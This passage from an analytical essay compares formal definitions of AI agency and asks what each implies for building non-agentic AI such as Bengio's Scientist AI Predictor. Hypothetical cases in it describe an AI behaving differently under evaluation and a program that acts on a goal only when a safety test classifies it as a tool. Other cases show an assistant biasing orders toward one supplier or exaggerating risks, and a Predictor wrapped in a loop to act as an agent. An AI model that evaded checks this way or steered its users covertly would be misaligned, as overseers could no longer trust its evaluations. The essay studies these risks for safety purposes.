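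The compendium's dimensions also overlap. Lassiter and Bent list one measure of tool use under both environmental interaction and goal-directed behaviour, and one measure of cost per completed task under both learning and goal-directed behaviour. A system that improved on either measure would therefore seem to improve on two dimensions.

### The Functional Intentionality Test

The compendium includes one scheme that turns a list of properties into a single number. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes the Functional Intentionality Test to help decide how much oversight a system needs. The test's five dimensions come from the criteria that lawyers and philosophers use to infer a person's intent from conduct. An evaluator scores each dimension from 0 to 4 by watching the system's behaviour, without access to its internals.

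- Purpose: whether the system keeps to a stable goal despite ambiguity and attempts to redirect it.
- Foresight: whether it anticipates consequences and uses them in deciding.
- Volition: whether it starts subtasks or uses tools without a specific instruction.
- Temporal commitment: whether it keeps its plans through long or interrupted tasks.
- Coherence: whether its steps, explanations and actions fit together.

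The overall score is the unweighted average of the five scores. An average below 1 is level 0, from 1 to below 2 is level 1, from 2 to below 3 is level 2, from 3 to below 3.6 is level 3, and 3.6 or above is level 4.

With equal weighting, a system with no goal at all could still reach level 3, because full marks on everything else would give it an average of 3.2. Such a system may be impossible, since it is hard to see how anything could stay committed to a plan without a goal. But if purpose and temporal commitment always rise together, the test counts much the same property twice.

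This example applies the test to the same language model in two settings. Suppose a shop's website has stopped working. In one setting, the owner asks the model what to do, and it replies with a list of checks and a warning that restarting the server could lose recent orders. In the other, it runs in a loop with access to the server. It reads the logs, tries a repair that fails, tries another, stops to handle an unrelated alert, and returns to the repair. Plausible scores would be as follows.

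| Dimension | One answer | In a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 2 (keeps to the goal within one exchange) | 3 (keeps to it through a distraction) |
| Foresight | 3 (sees a delayed consequence) | 3 |
| Volition | 1 (fills small gaps in the request) | 3 (launches several steps by itself) |
| Temporal commitment | 0 (stops after replying) | 3 (resumes after an interruption) |
| Coherence | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 1.8 | 3.0 |
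| Level | 1 | 3 |

All six extra points come from purpose, volition and temporal commitment, which the software around the model makes possible. Foresight and coherence come from the model and do not change. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend using the profile to guide design, for example by reducing memory to limit temporal commitment.

The level is much less reliable than the profile. If a second evaluator gave the single answer one more point for purpose and the loop one point less for coherence, their averages would be 2.0 and 2.8. Both would then be at level 2, and a rule that applied only from level 3 would cover neither. Chiappetta and Mahari call the thresholds provisional and say that nobody has yet validated the test or measured how well its evaluators agree. They apply it only to a hypothetical contract-drafting system, which they score at about 3.0, and warn that a system might behave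 differently under evaluation.

On other lists, the two settings differ in kind. Bent and Foster would count the model in the loop as an agent, but not the same model answering once. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would probably count both as agents, since they give ChatGPT-3.5 a nonzero level on every property.

There is some evidence that ordinary judgements depend on who chooses the means. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports experiments in which people read about an AI that raised money by hacking bank accounts and rated each party's causal role from 0 to 100. When the user had asked for the hacking, the user scored 82 and the AI 62. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the user scored 51 and the AI 80. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference. In a further study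 that split the AI into a language model and an agentic component, participants rated the agentic component as more of a cause. These ratings concern responsibility for harm, so they show only indirectly what people count as an agent.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues instead list four conditions, taken largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran and colleagues, to argue that an observer can't apply any of them without a prior choice.

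To apply these definitions, one must first decide where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. Abel and colleagues cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, the random number generator in a neural network that acts at random can fall inside or outside the boundary, and the choice can change whether the system passes a test. If the generator is part of the model, a language model that picks its words at random fails McGregor and colleagues' test, which only deterministic policies pass. If the random numbers are an input from outside, the same model passes.

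To be the source of its own actions, a system must do more than transmit an outside force. A bird flapping its wings acts, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not. Abel and colleagues argue that any causal test of this depends on which variables the observer includes. Every criterion based on goals requires a choice about how to rule out goals that fit trivially. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but its rule for responding to temperature never does, so it is adaptive only if a change in output is enough.

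Abel and colleagues claim that two plausible choices of causal variables can lead to different answers about whether an agent is present, but they give no worked case. The mouse on the ice, which chooses a direction based on the odds, is one such case if a floorboard on the right squeaks. Two observers can model this mouse accurately using different variables. The first records the mouse's choice and whether it gets the cheese. When this observer moves the cheese to the left, the mouse changes its policy, so the causal procedure finds a decision and an agent. The second records the mouse's choice and whether the floor squeaks. When this observer moves the squeaky board to the left, the mouse still chooses right, so the procedure finds no agent.

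### Whether the choice is arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their argument shows only that an observer has to choose a frame, not that every choice is equally good. The observer who records squeaks has learned that the mouse doesn't care about squeaks. The procedure finds the agent once that observer adds the cheese to the model, and it still finds the agent when the observer who records the cheese adds the squeaks.

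Adding variables to a model does not always settle the question so clearly. Kenton and colleagues' thermometer counts as a decision when the model leaves out its blueprint, but when the model includes the blueprint, the blueprint counts as the decision instead.

Frames can also differ in what they predict. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's stance might provide a rule for choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power. The model with the cheese is better by that rule because it predicts that the mouse will switch sides when the odds change. The rule doesn't help when two frames predict equally well. For example, if a mouse has only ever encountered cheddar, a frame in which it wants cheddar and one in which it wants any cheese fit its behavior equally well.

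Another check is whether the answer changes with the frame. If an observer can be strict or lenient about each of the four conditions, there are 16 frames. Being lenient about the boundary would mean including a system's designers. A thermostat is an agent in all eight frames that include its designers. In the other eight, it is an agent only if the observer is lenient about the other three conditions, so it passes in nine of the 16 frames. An adult human passes in all of them. The stone that happens to fit the pipe passes in none, because it never changes and nobody designed it to fit.

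The number nine is arbitrary, since someone else could draw up the options differently. But the exercise separates systems whose status barely depends on the frame from those whose status depends almost entirely on it. People already disagree about thermostats, and calling such a device an agent means little without stating the frame.

Physicists have a rule for converting a car's speed in one frame into its speed in another. Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically, so there is no rule for converting one observer's verdict into another's. Until such a rule exists, a company could draw the boundary around a model's weights and truthfully describe its product as a fixed function, even if the model, its memory and the surrounding software together were running a website.

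## Whether agency divides into components

Bengio and colleagues' plan to remove goal-directedness while keeping intelligence assumes that agency can be separated into components. People who assert or deny this may have any of three claims in mind.

### Three meanings of "separable"

Two components are separable in existence if some possible system has one and lacks the other. A printed tide table contains accurate predictions but has no goals, so prediction and goals are separable in this sense. One example is enough to prove separability, even if the system is useless or hard to build.

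Components of agency are separable on paper if a formalism lets someone change one and leave the others alone. A partially observable Markov decision process specifies rewards separately from how the world works, so a modeller can switch a mouse's reward from cheese to water without changing anything else. This separation is a feature of the notation, and the mouse's brain may have no corresponding parts. In Biehl and Virgo's framework, even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it acts on a hidden world, so the formalism can describe actions that the machine never takes.

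Two components of agency are separable in training if some real training method produces a system with one and without the other. Developers need to know whether this is true, and no definition can establish it. Suppose one mouse plans its route on a map of a maze, while another has learned only the habit "left, left, right". Both reach the cheese. If the experimenter makes them thirsty, the first mouse goes to the water at the opposite end, and the second goes to where the cheese was. An observer who had watched them only when they were hungry could not have told which mouse's goal could be changed separately from its knowledge of the maze.

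Many trained systems learn a policy directly from the reward signal, without an explicit model of the world. The forum post *orthogonality is expensive* discusses reinforcement learners of this kind. A policy that is optimal for one reward may do very badly for another. Developers often prefer such systems anyway because they take less computation to run. The planning is done during training, so each action afterwards takes one pass through the network instead of a search.

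Separability in training implies separability in existence, since whatever training produces exists. The reverse does not hold, and separability on paper implies neither.

### The criteria side by side

An asterisk marks a verdict that follows from a criterion, or seems to, but that no source states.

| | Intentional stance | Agents and devices | Causal definition | MEG | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
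| Kind of verdict | How much the stance helps prediction, with no fixed threshold | Probability | Yes or no for each decision | Amount for each target | Level on each property, sometimes with minimum requirements |
| Relative to | Other practicable ways of predicting | Priors over goals and devices | Variables in the model | Targets and environment | Properties chosen and evaluator's judgement |
| Parts | Beliefs and desires, attributed together | World model, goal and error rate, tested together | One condition | One score | Several, by construction |
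| Stone in the pipe | Not an agent* | Can pass by accident | Not an agent | 0, or 6.9 if its size counts as a choice* | Not an agent* |
| Thermostat | Has a few beliefs | Borderline | Only with its creation process | 0.22 or 0.69 per decision, depending on the goal* | Has some properties and lacks others* |
| AlphaGo's policy network | Agent within Go* | Agent | Only with its training* | Above 0, but too hard to compute* | Fails where memory is required* |
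| Frozen policy | Freezing changes nothing* | Can be an agent* | Usually only with its training | Freezing changes nothing* | Fails where adaptation is required* |
| Language model, one answer | Weak case* | Little evidence* | Only if the answer depends on its effects* | Uninformative if the target is its own text | Lists disagree* |
| Language model in a loop | Strong case* | More evidence* | Agent if it can learn from earlier attempts* | Testable on outcomes beyond its text* | Agent for Bent and Foster* |

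The intentional stance and the agents-and-devices test each lead to a single verdict on a whole description, whose parts predict behavior only in combination. In Orseau and colleagues' agents-and-devices test, an observer needs the agent description's map, goal and error rate together to predict moves. The observer can change one part separately, for example by replacing the magenta balloon with the blue one as the triangle's goal, and recalculate. But the resulting probability applies to the whole description, and there is no separate probability that the triangle has a goal.

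Biehl and Virgo's test is slightly easier to divide into components. An observer can check a machine's beliefs without mentioning any goal, but must attribute beliefs to the machine before checking whether its actions serve a goal.

The causal definition and MEG each apply one condition to particular decisions or targets, so they divide agency by subject matter. Suppose a language model in a loop keeps a website running and sometimes restarts the server. It tries something else if restarts stop helping, but carries on as before if the price of a restart rises tenfold. On the causal definition, it is an agent with respect to the site's running but not with respect to the cost. Similarly, a mouse can have an MEG of 0.69 towards the cheese and 0 towards the side on which it ends up. The subjects are not fully independent, because MEG towards a distant outcome cannot exceed MEG towards the nearer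 variables through which the whole effect passes.

Dividing agency into components this way does not distinguish a system's pursuit of a goal from its ability to achieve it, so Everitt and colleagues had to measure skills separately.

Only the criteria that list properties divide agency into components by definition. Each property has its own scale, so the properties can always be scored separately. Some pairs also vary independently in real systems. For example, a thermostat acts on the world more directly than a chatbot but has less freedom in how it acts. Other pairs may not, such as purpose and temporal commitment, which Chiappetta and Mahari score separately.

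### What competence requires

Some parts of agency seem to come with others. The best evidence for this concerns world models, which predict how the world responds to actions. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people apply the term to learned simulators and video generators, and even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model. Researchers at Google DeepMind use the term more narrowly in two theorems.

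Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider a system that must keep making good decisions when its surroundings change. They model the surroundings as a causal graph with probabilities attached. An experimenter can fix, shift or reverse a variable, or do any of these with some probability. The system knows which change has occurred, and the observer knows the system's utility function.

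An observer can infer what a mouse knows from where it looks for cheese. Suppose the mouse knows that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, but the observer does not. The experimenter announces that with probability *q* someone has moved the cheese to the left. Going right then succeeds with probability (1 − *q*) × 0.9, which falls below one half when *q* passes 4/9. An observer who sees the mouse switch sides at that point can calculate the 0.9. Repeating the experiment with and without a cat in the room would show whether the mouse knows that the cat affects where the cheese is.

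The theorem generalises this. If a system chooses optimally after every such change, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences its utility, including variables it cannot observe. This fails in a few finely tuned worlds, such as those where a variable affects only the spread of the utility and never its average. If the system falls slightly short of optimal, the observer recovers an approximate model, with an error roughly proportional to the shortfall, and may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with the causal model can work out good decisions after such changes.

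The assumptions are strong. The system must cope with a very large set of changes, and its decision must not influence the variables on which its utility depends. The second condition allows diagnosing a disease but not treating it. It even excludes Kenton and colleagues' mouse on the ice, whose choice affects its position. Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without this condition, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, extends the result in this way.

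Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, let actions affect the world and vary the goal instead of the surroundings. Their agent is a policy that takes a goal as input, much as an assistant receives an instruction. The environment is a fully observed Markov decision process without rewards. It has finitely many states and fixed rules, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a list of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists, and its depth is the length of the longest list. The agent is competent to depth *n* with failure rate δ if, for every goal of at most that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

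The proof treats goals as bets. Suppose a mouse on ice succeeds three times in four when it tries to step right, and must try 20 times from the middle square. Its goal is to succeed either at most *r* times or more than *r* times, and its first move commits it to one of these. When *r* = 14, the better bet is "more than 14", which wins 62 per cent of the time. When *r* = 15, it is "at most 15", which wins 59 per cent of the time. From this switch, an observer can infer that the chance of a successful step is about 15/20, even though the mouse never states a probability.

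For a transition with true probability *P*, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With *P* = 0.75 and goals up to depth 101, an optimal agent reveals the probability to within 0.061. The bound rises to 0.087 for an agent that succeeds only half as often as an optimal one. The guarantee is weak for rare events, because an error that is small in absolute terms can be many times the probability itself.

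A second theorem covers myopic agents, whose goals must all be achieved at the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, an observer can learn nothing useful about the transition probabilities from its choices. A mouse trying to reach the right-hand square in one step only needs to know which step is more likely to get it there, so it can choose perfectly whether that step works 51 or 99 per cent of the time.

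Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption that an agent is competent at all goals. It proves that any imperfect policy without memory falls below any fixed standard on some sufficiently deep goal. This is consistent with the 2025 theorem, which limits the depth of goals, but it weakens the idea that testing an imperfect agent on ever deeper goals could reveal an ever more accurate world model. The paper therefore certifies an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. An online shopping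 agent, for example, may understand the checkout form but be quite wrong about pages it never needs. The procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge but can't be used to learn how the world works from the agent.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only good average performance and allows random policies, which helps explain why models could still be recovered from the agents that failed at some goals. A recovered model shows how often each step works, but in general it can't show whether a mouse that has just slipped would have kept its footing if it had stepped the other way.

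Another complaint, from Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, is that the goals are unnatural and that succeeding at them amounts to modelling the transition probabilities. They instead calculate how much an optimal policy for one ordinary reward function reveals to someone who knew nothing about the world beforehand. With *n* states and *m* actions, it reveals exactly *n* log *m* bits for any reward function that is not the same everywhere. There are *m*ⁿ deterministic policies, and each is optimal in an equal share of possible worlds, because relabelling the actions turns a world that favours one policy into a world that favours another. For 20 states and five actions this comes to about 46 bits, while a full description of such a world needs 1,900 separate probabilities. An agent can therefore pursue a single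 goal perfectly while its policy reveals very little about the world.

When the agent sees only part of the world, the result holds for some ways of stating the goals but not others. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to random policies and hidden states. But in the proof for hidden states, the optimal policy moves almost entirely at random after its opening bet, and the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has done so. Cifuentes concedes that the result might be false if the agent is penalized for taking too long, and that it fails if goals refer to what the agent observes. Nayebi uses tests on observations and finds that the hidden rules can't be recovered from good performance on them without further assumptions. Good performance does require the agent's memory to distinguish situations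 that call for different predictions, as long as the tasks depend on the difference.

Different abilities therefore require different knowledge. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to changed surroundings requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed world. For example, if damp and mould always appear together, an agent can plan well in its usual world without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know once somebody installs a dehumidifier.

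### Why a world model does not bring goals

Both theorems show that a system good at pursuing objectives has a model, but neither proves that anything with a model pursues objectives. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any sufficiently accurate approximation of the transition probabilities. A written list of those probabilities would qualify, even though it makes no choices.

The goals in these theorems also come from outside. In the 2025 paper the goal is an input to the policy, and in the 2024 paper the observer knows the utility function in advance. The observer recovers a description of the world with no rewards in it. Richens and Everitt's converse theorem shows that the same causal model yields good decisions for any utility function over its variables. A mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that avoids it could use the same model equally well, so having the model doesn't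 show which kind of mouse it is.

The proofs depend on the observer knowing the goal. If a mouse switches sides at *q* = 4/9, an observer who knows that it wants cheese can conclude that it gives the right-hand side a probability of 0.9. But a mouse with the opposite desire and mirrored beliefs would switch at the same point. Richens and colleagues describe a triangle of goal, policy and world model, in which an observer can work out any one from the other two, although that can take evidence from several goals or several environments. The goal and world model are thus separable in theory, but not by an observer who has only the policy.

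Richens and colleagues add that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A table listing the right move for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, because an outsider could extract the probabilities by querying it.

Pursuing many long-range goals well therefore requires knowledge of the world, but having that knowledge does not require pursuing any goals. This leaves open whether the two can be separated in training. Richens and colleagues suggest that training on some tasks may give a system a world model that helps with tasks it never practised, which would explain how abilities spread. Neither theorem addresses whether training that produces an accurate world model also tends to produce goals.

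### The case for indivisibility

Kenton and colleagues' actor and critic give some formal support to the view that agency doesn't divide into components, because together they steer towards reward but neither does so alone. A language model in a loop is similar. The weights by themselves only continue text, the surrounding software only passes messages and runs commands, and the memory only stores records. Lists of criteria that count the loop as an agent, but a model giving a single answer as a tool, therefore attribute agency to the whole system.

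Ferreira (2026) generalizes this in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, arguing that "Agency is an organizational property". On this view, a system may have a model, memory, tools, planning, goals and a feedback loop and still not behave like an agent in the stronger sense, so having these components is not enough to make it one. Ferreira's example is a personal assistant that picks up a critical warning from work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that its user has not moved for hours. The warning should come first, the alert can wait for a pause, and the messages need only a summary, unless one says that a child is on the way to hospital, in which case that would come first. An assistant that interrupts three times has perceived everything correctly and may have every tool it needs, but it lacks a way to use its commitments to decide when to act, ask or keep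 quiet.

Agency requires five elements working together: perception, intent, constraint, feedback, and a capacity to weigh what matters in the present situation. A system that lacks any one of them is not an agent, and systems that have all five can be agents to different degrees. Ferreira judges a system by whole episodes of behaviour, including episodes in which it rightly does nothing.

The example is a good argument that a list of parts is not enough to identify an agent, but it does not show that the parts cannot exist separately. Ferreira mentions two cases of one component without another: language models that reason fluently without lasting commitments, and memory systems that store facts without identifying when they are relevant. If all five elements are necessary, removing any one leaves something that is not an agent, as someone who believes the parts are separable would predict.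 A car is also an organised whole, yet its engine can run on a test bench. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, so it has no evidence about which of the five elements occur together in trained systems.

A more serious argument that agency is indivisible comes from how training works. A language model represents the world and selects its words in the same network, and training doesn't reserve one part for facts and another for goals. When Arghal and colleagues' model took a detour to fetch a key that opened nothing, its training may have left it with a false belief that keys lead to progress, or with a desire for keys. Either would explain the detour. There may be no further fact about the network that makes one explanation right, in which case belief and goal would be inseparable in the model itself as well as in an observer's account of it.

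But this entanglement is only partial. With the same weights, the model also headed for the goal square wherever the researchers put it, so they could redirect it by editing the text it read. Its tendency to head for the key persisted despite the instructions. Further training might remove that tendency, but if it shares weights with the model's knowledge of keys, the training could damage that knowledge too.

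## What each criterion implies for building AI without agency

Proposals to build capable AI that is not an agent are older than most of the formal criteria. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which displays the best route and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. In 2019 Eric Drexler, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, described a future in which many AI services each carry out a bounded task, such as developing other systems, and nobody needs a single general agent with goals of its own. MacDermott and colleagues mention that Dennett also called for AI that is deliberately not an agent.

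A little extra code would turn a program that displays the best route into one that drives it. A developer who promises a tool therefore needs an argument that the finished product is not an agent and will not become one. The argument has four premises:

1. A criterion classes the system as not an agent.
2. The verdict holds for the whole deployed system as well as for the model inside it.
3. The verdict survives new situations and further training.
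4. Somebody can check that it does.

Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI assistant that manages medicine stocks. It could answer questions about current stock, draw up an ordering plan on request, remember past shortages, and place orders on its own initiative.

### Getting a verdict of "not an agent"

The agents-and-devices test gives designers an incentive to find shorter descriptions of their systems, even if the systems' behavior stays the same. It would class a neural network that names the disease in a chest X-ray as an agent because the network's aim, like that of AlphaGo's policy network, is much shorter to state than its weights. If the designer found a short list of rules that produced the same labels, the network could stop counting as an agent, although patients would get the same diagnoses. A computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine by following a few simple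 instructions, would probably be a borderline case, like the thermostat. The intentional stance has a similar drawback, because a system can stop counting as an agent when people find another practical way to predict it.

A designer can't make a system score zero on MEG towards every target, because any deterministic system scores the maximum towards some target that records what it does. The designer has to choose which outcomes matter and show that the system scores low towards those. Suppose the hospital's assistant buys insulin from either of two equally reliable suppliers and always picks the more expensive one. Its choice of supplier scores 0 towards the hospital's stock, since the shelves fill up either way, but 0.69 per order towards the expensive supplier's income, which a tester who looked only at the stock would miss.

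A high score can also be misleading. Suppose it rains on half of all days, a forecaster knows each morning whether it will, and people carry umbrellas exactly when the forecast is for rain. A forecaster who always tells the truth and one who cares only about umbrellas both score 0.69 a day for the goal of people having umbrellas when they need them. The causal definition can distinguish the two, because only the truthful one would forecast the same way if nobody heard the forecasts.

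To build a system that is not an agent under the causal definition, a designer has to prevent it from adapting to the effects of its outputs. The simplest way is to freeze its policy and give it no memory. Definitions that list required properties are even easier to avoid meeting, since leaving out one property is enough.

### What a useful assistant would keep

| Criterion | What the designer removes | Answering | Planning on request | Remembering | Taking initiative |
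|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Behaviour that people predict best by assuming beliefs and desires | On narrow subjects | By a known procedure | Yes | By fixed rules |
| Agents and devices | Mechanisms harder to describe than their aim | If the mechanism is simple | If the mechanism is simple | Yes | By fixed rules |
| Causal definition | Adaptation to the effects of its outputs | Yes | Yes | Facts, but not lessons from its own actions | By fixed rules |
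| MEG | Goal-like influence on the chosen targets | If the answers do not steer a target | Not for a chosen target | Yes | Not for a chosen target |
| Lists (Bent, Foster) | One required property, such as memory | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The causal definition allows planning because a plan can be an answer to a factual question. If staff ask how to keep insulin in stock over a holiday, the assistant can report which orders would work if somebody placed them, and its report doesn't depend on whether anybody will. MEG is less permissive. If the assistant's plans are good and staff follow them, the shelves stay full, and the assistant scores highly for goal-directedness towards keeping them full.

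The last row has the oddest result, because neither Bent nor Foster would call an assistant an agent if it forgot everything between sessions, even if it placed orders that nobody asked for. A regulator who adopted such a list would ban memory but still allow systems to act without being asked.

### From the model to the product

Under each of these criteria, the verdict on a model can change when somebody puts it in a loop with memory and tools. A company can test the product it ships, but a hospital's technicians might connect an assistant that only drafts orders to the system that places them. For the verdict to hold for the deployed system, the company must either control how customers use the model or get them to repeat the test.

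Drexler's services raise the same problem on a larger scale. One service might forecast demand for medicines, another negotiate prices and a third place orders. Each does a bounded task and might pass as a tool. But if they pass their results to one another, the whole may adapt its purchasing whenever the effects of its orders change, which is the causal definition's criterion for agency. Kenton and colleagues' actor-critic example shows that a system can pursue a goal that none of its parts pursues.

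New situations are a problem mainly for criteria that rely on observed behaviour. An assistant that orders the same quantities every month looks like a device, and its MEG towards the stock may be close to zero. If it has learned to hoard when supplies run short, its behaviour won't show this until there is a real or simulated shortage.

Less obviously, further training can also change the verdict that a system is not an agent. Bengio and colleagues hold that a language model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, but that developers typically make it so afterwards by training it to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. A company can have this effect without retraining a model. Suppose it sells two frozen versions of the hospital assistant, one of which exaggerates the risk of shortages, and after a year keeps whichever version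 more hospitals renewed. Neither version adapts, but the company's choice depends on how hospitals respond. If the exaggerations had driven customers away, the company would have kept the other version. On the causal definition, the frozen assistant is not an agent, but the assistant and the company's selection process together form one that aims at renewals. Retraining on thousands of records of how staff reacted would do the same thing much more precisely.

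### Whether anyone can check

The intentional stance and the lists are the easiest criteria to apply, but they rely on judgement. The other three are impractical to apply in full to a large language model. A developer can instead examine how the system was made and show that its training never rewarded it for its effects. That requires access to the training records, which outsiders seldom have.

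*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a more general limit. Any procedure that examines an agent's program, always finishes, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe" is wrong about at least one program. The counterexample is a program that runs the procedure on itself, then makes a dangerous request if the output is "safe" and a harmless one if it is "unsafe". The theorem concerns safety, but the same method would defeat a test for agency, using a program that pursues a goal only if the test classifies it as a tool.

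The theorem is less discouraging because the mistake can be a false alarm. An inspector who rejects every program they do not fully understand will reject many harmless ones, including the program in the proof, but need never approve a dangerous one. In response to the suggestion that a test could cover only a small class of agents, the paper points out that somebody must then decide which programs belong to the class. This is a serious difficulty for someone judging other people's programs, but a developer can write the system to fit the class from the start.

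Even a correct verdict would not make a system safe, as the frozen policy that ran past the coin shows.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI to explain the world instead of acting in it. One component, the world model, proposes theories about what caused the data and gives more weight to theories that are short and fit the data well. The other, the inference machine, estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is right, averaged over the theories. Suppose two theories explain the evidence equally well, and one gives a new drug a 40 per cent chance of damaging the liver while the other gives it none. The inference machine should answer 20 per cent. Ordinary training might produce a model that settles on one of the two theories and is overconfident.

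Of the three parts of agency, the Scientist AI design keeps intelligence, aims to eliminate goal-directedness, and restricts affordances as a precaution. Scientist AI can only output probabilities, and since each consistent question has one correct probability, it cannot choose among answers. Bengio and colleagues define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another when everything else is equal. By this standard, a classifier that learns to report accurate probabilities has no goal, but one whose training gives double weight to one class does. Many spam filters would therefore have a goal, since their makers consider blocking a legitimate email worse than letting spam through.

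The system could still help to plan research. Suppose two theories are equally likely. An experiment gives no information about which is true if both predict its result equally well, and a full bit if it must come out positive under the first theory and negative under the second. Bengio and colleagues propose training a separate generator to suggest informative experiments, which people would carry out. By their own definition, this generator seems to prefer some outcomes to others. They recognise that it might tamper with its sources of information, and suggest excluding such tampering from the experiments it can consider.

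In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published a more formal account, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The team included researchers from LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025. They focus on the component that estimates probabilities, which they call the Predictor. Their training scheme has two main requirements.

A language model that learns to continue human text may also learn to imitate the writers' wish to deceive or to protect themselves. Each item in the Predictor's training data is therefore labelled as either a direct observation, such as a measurement, or a record that somebody said something. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards is recorded as a fact about what the society stated in 2025, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true.

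The other requirement is consequence-invariance, which means that nothing in training may reward or select a version of the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. This rules out reinforcement learning on real outcomes. It also rules out choosing between saved versions by their accuracy after release, because a version whose forecasts made people more predictable could score higher. Developers may still record what happened after release and use it as evidence when training a later version.

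On the causal definition, that last permission need not allow the feedback that turned the hospital assistant into part of an agent. The later Predictor would learn how the world reacts, but its reward would not depend on the reaction. Its answers would change if the world worked differently, but they would do so even if nobody were going to read them, so the causal procedure would not label them decisions.

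The agents-and-devices test is less helpful. The Predictor's goal and its mechanism can be described about equally briefly, both as "report the probability that the evidence supports", so the odds of agent versus device would stay near even. A prior that penalises slow programs would favour the agent description, because calculating those probabilities exactly takes far too long, and the Predictor would then count as an agent.

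### How strong the safety argument is

The 2026 paper doesn't claim that training will always produce an honest Predictor. It gives a bound on the chance of a dangerous one, meaning a Predictor whose answers raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount, even with a filter that withholds answers it predicts to be harmful:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is measured before training, with Predictors grouped by how well they fit the training objective. It is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

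Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a difficult harm requires many coordinated mistakes. If a plot required the Predictor to label twenty dangerous steps as safe, and it made each mistake independently with probability 1/10, it would make all twenty with probability 10⁻²⁰. A hidden goal would make the mistakes correlated, so the argument also depends on Predictors with hidden goals being rare at the start and on training not favouring them. Bengio and colleagues think training won't favour them because, under consequence-invariance, no training signal would point towards dangerous Predictors.

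The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of *C* and *R*, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. The paper argues that they are but does not measure them. *R* would be hard to estimate by sampling, because almost no untrained network predicts as well as a trained one. The paper also leaves several topics for later work, including the algorithm that would sort the training data, the safety of agents built on the Predictor, and what happens when several Predictors interact.

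### A predictor inside a loop

The most common objection is that anyone could turn the Predictor into an agent. A short program could list ten possible actions, query the Predictor for the probability that each achieves some goal, carry out the one most likely to succeed, add the result to the next query and repeat. The Predictor would have no memory or goal of its own, but the program would supply both. The combined system's capability would be limited mainly by the Predictor's knowledge. Bengio and colleagues concede that the overall system may be an agent even if the Predictor is not.

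They reply that the agency would then be in ordinary code, which people can read and restrict, rather than hidden in a network's weights. A second copy of the Predictor can act as a guardrail by estimating the harm each action might do and blocking any action whose estimated harm exceeds a threshold. Bengio and colleagues (2025) add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards, and that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties. *AI Safety* (2026) also treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system that includes independent verification and operational controls.

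This is a good reply for a developer who controls the whole product, because the developer then has to supervise a visible goal instead of detecting a hidden one. It doesn't stop a user who has a copy of the Predictor from running it without the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues class that as misuse and exclude it from their guarantee. A government that wanted to rely on Scientist AI would therefore have to control access to the Predictor much as it would control access to a powerful agent.

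### The agents a predictor models

A system that understands the world has to understand the people in it, including dishonest ones. An accurate Predictor would give high probability to a persuasive lie when asked what a fraudster would write next. The 2026 paper argues that one could recover an ordinary language model from the Predictor by asking for the probability of each possible next word. Repeatedly sampling the fraudster's next word from these probabilities would produce text that serves the fraudster's aims.

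Marking the data is meant to keep the imitation of people separate from advice. A Predictor could give a 90 per cent probability that a fraudster will call an investment safe and a 2 per cent probability that the investment is safe. The user is then in danger only if they mistake the first probability for the second. This protection depends on the full training scheme, but for the short term Bengio and colleagues propose making guardrails by further training existing language models, which have already learned to imitate people.

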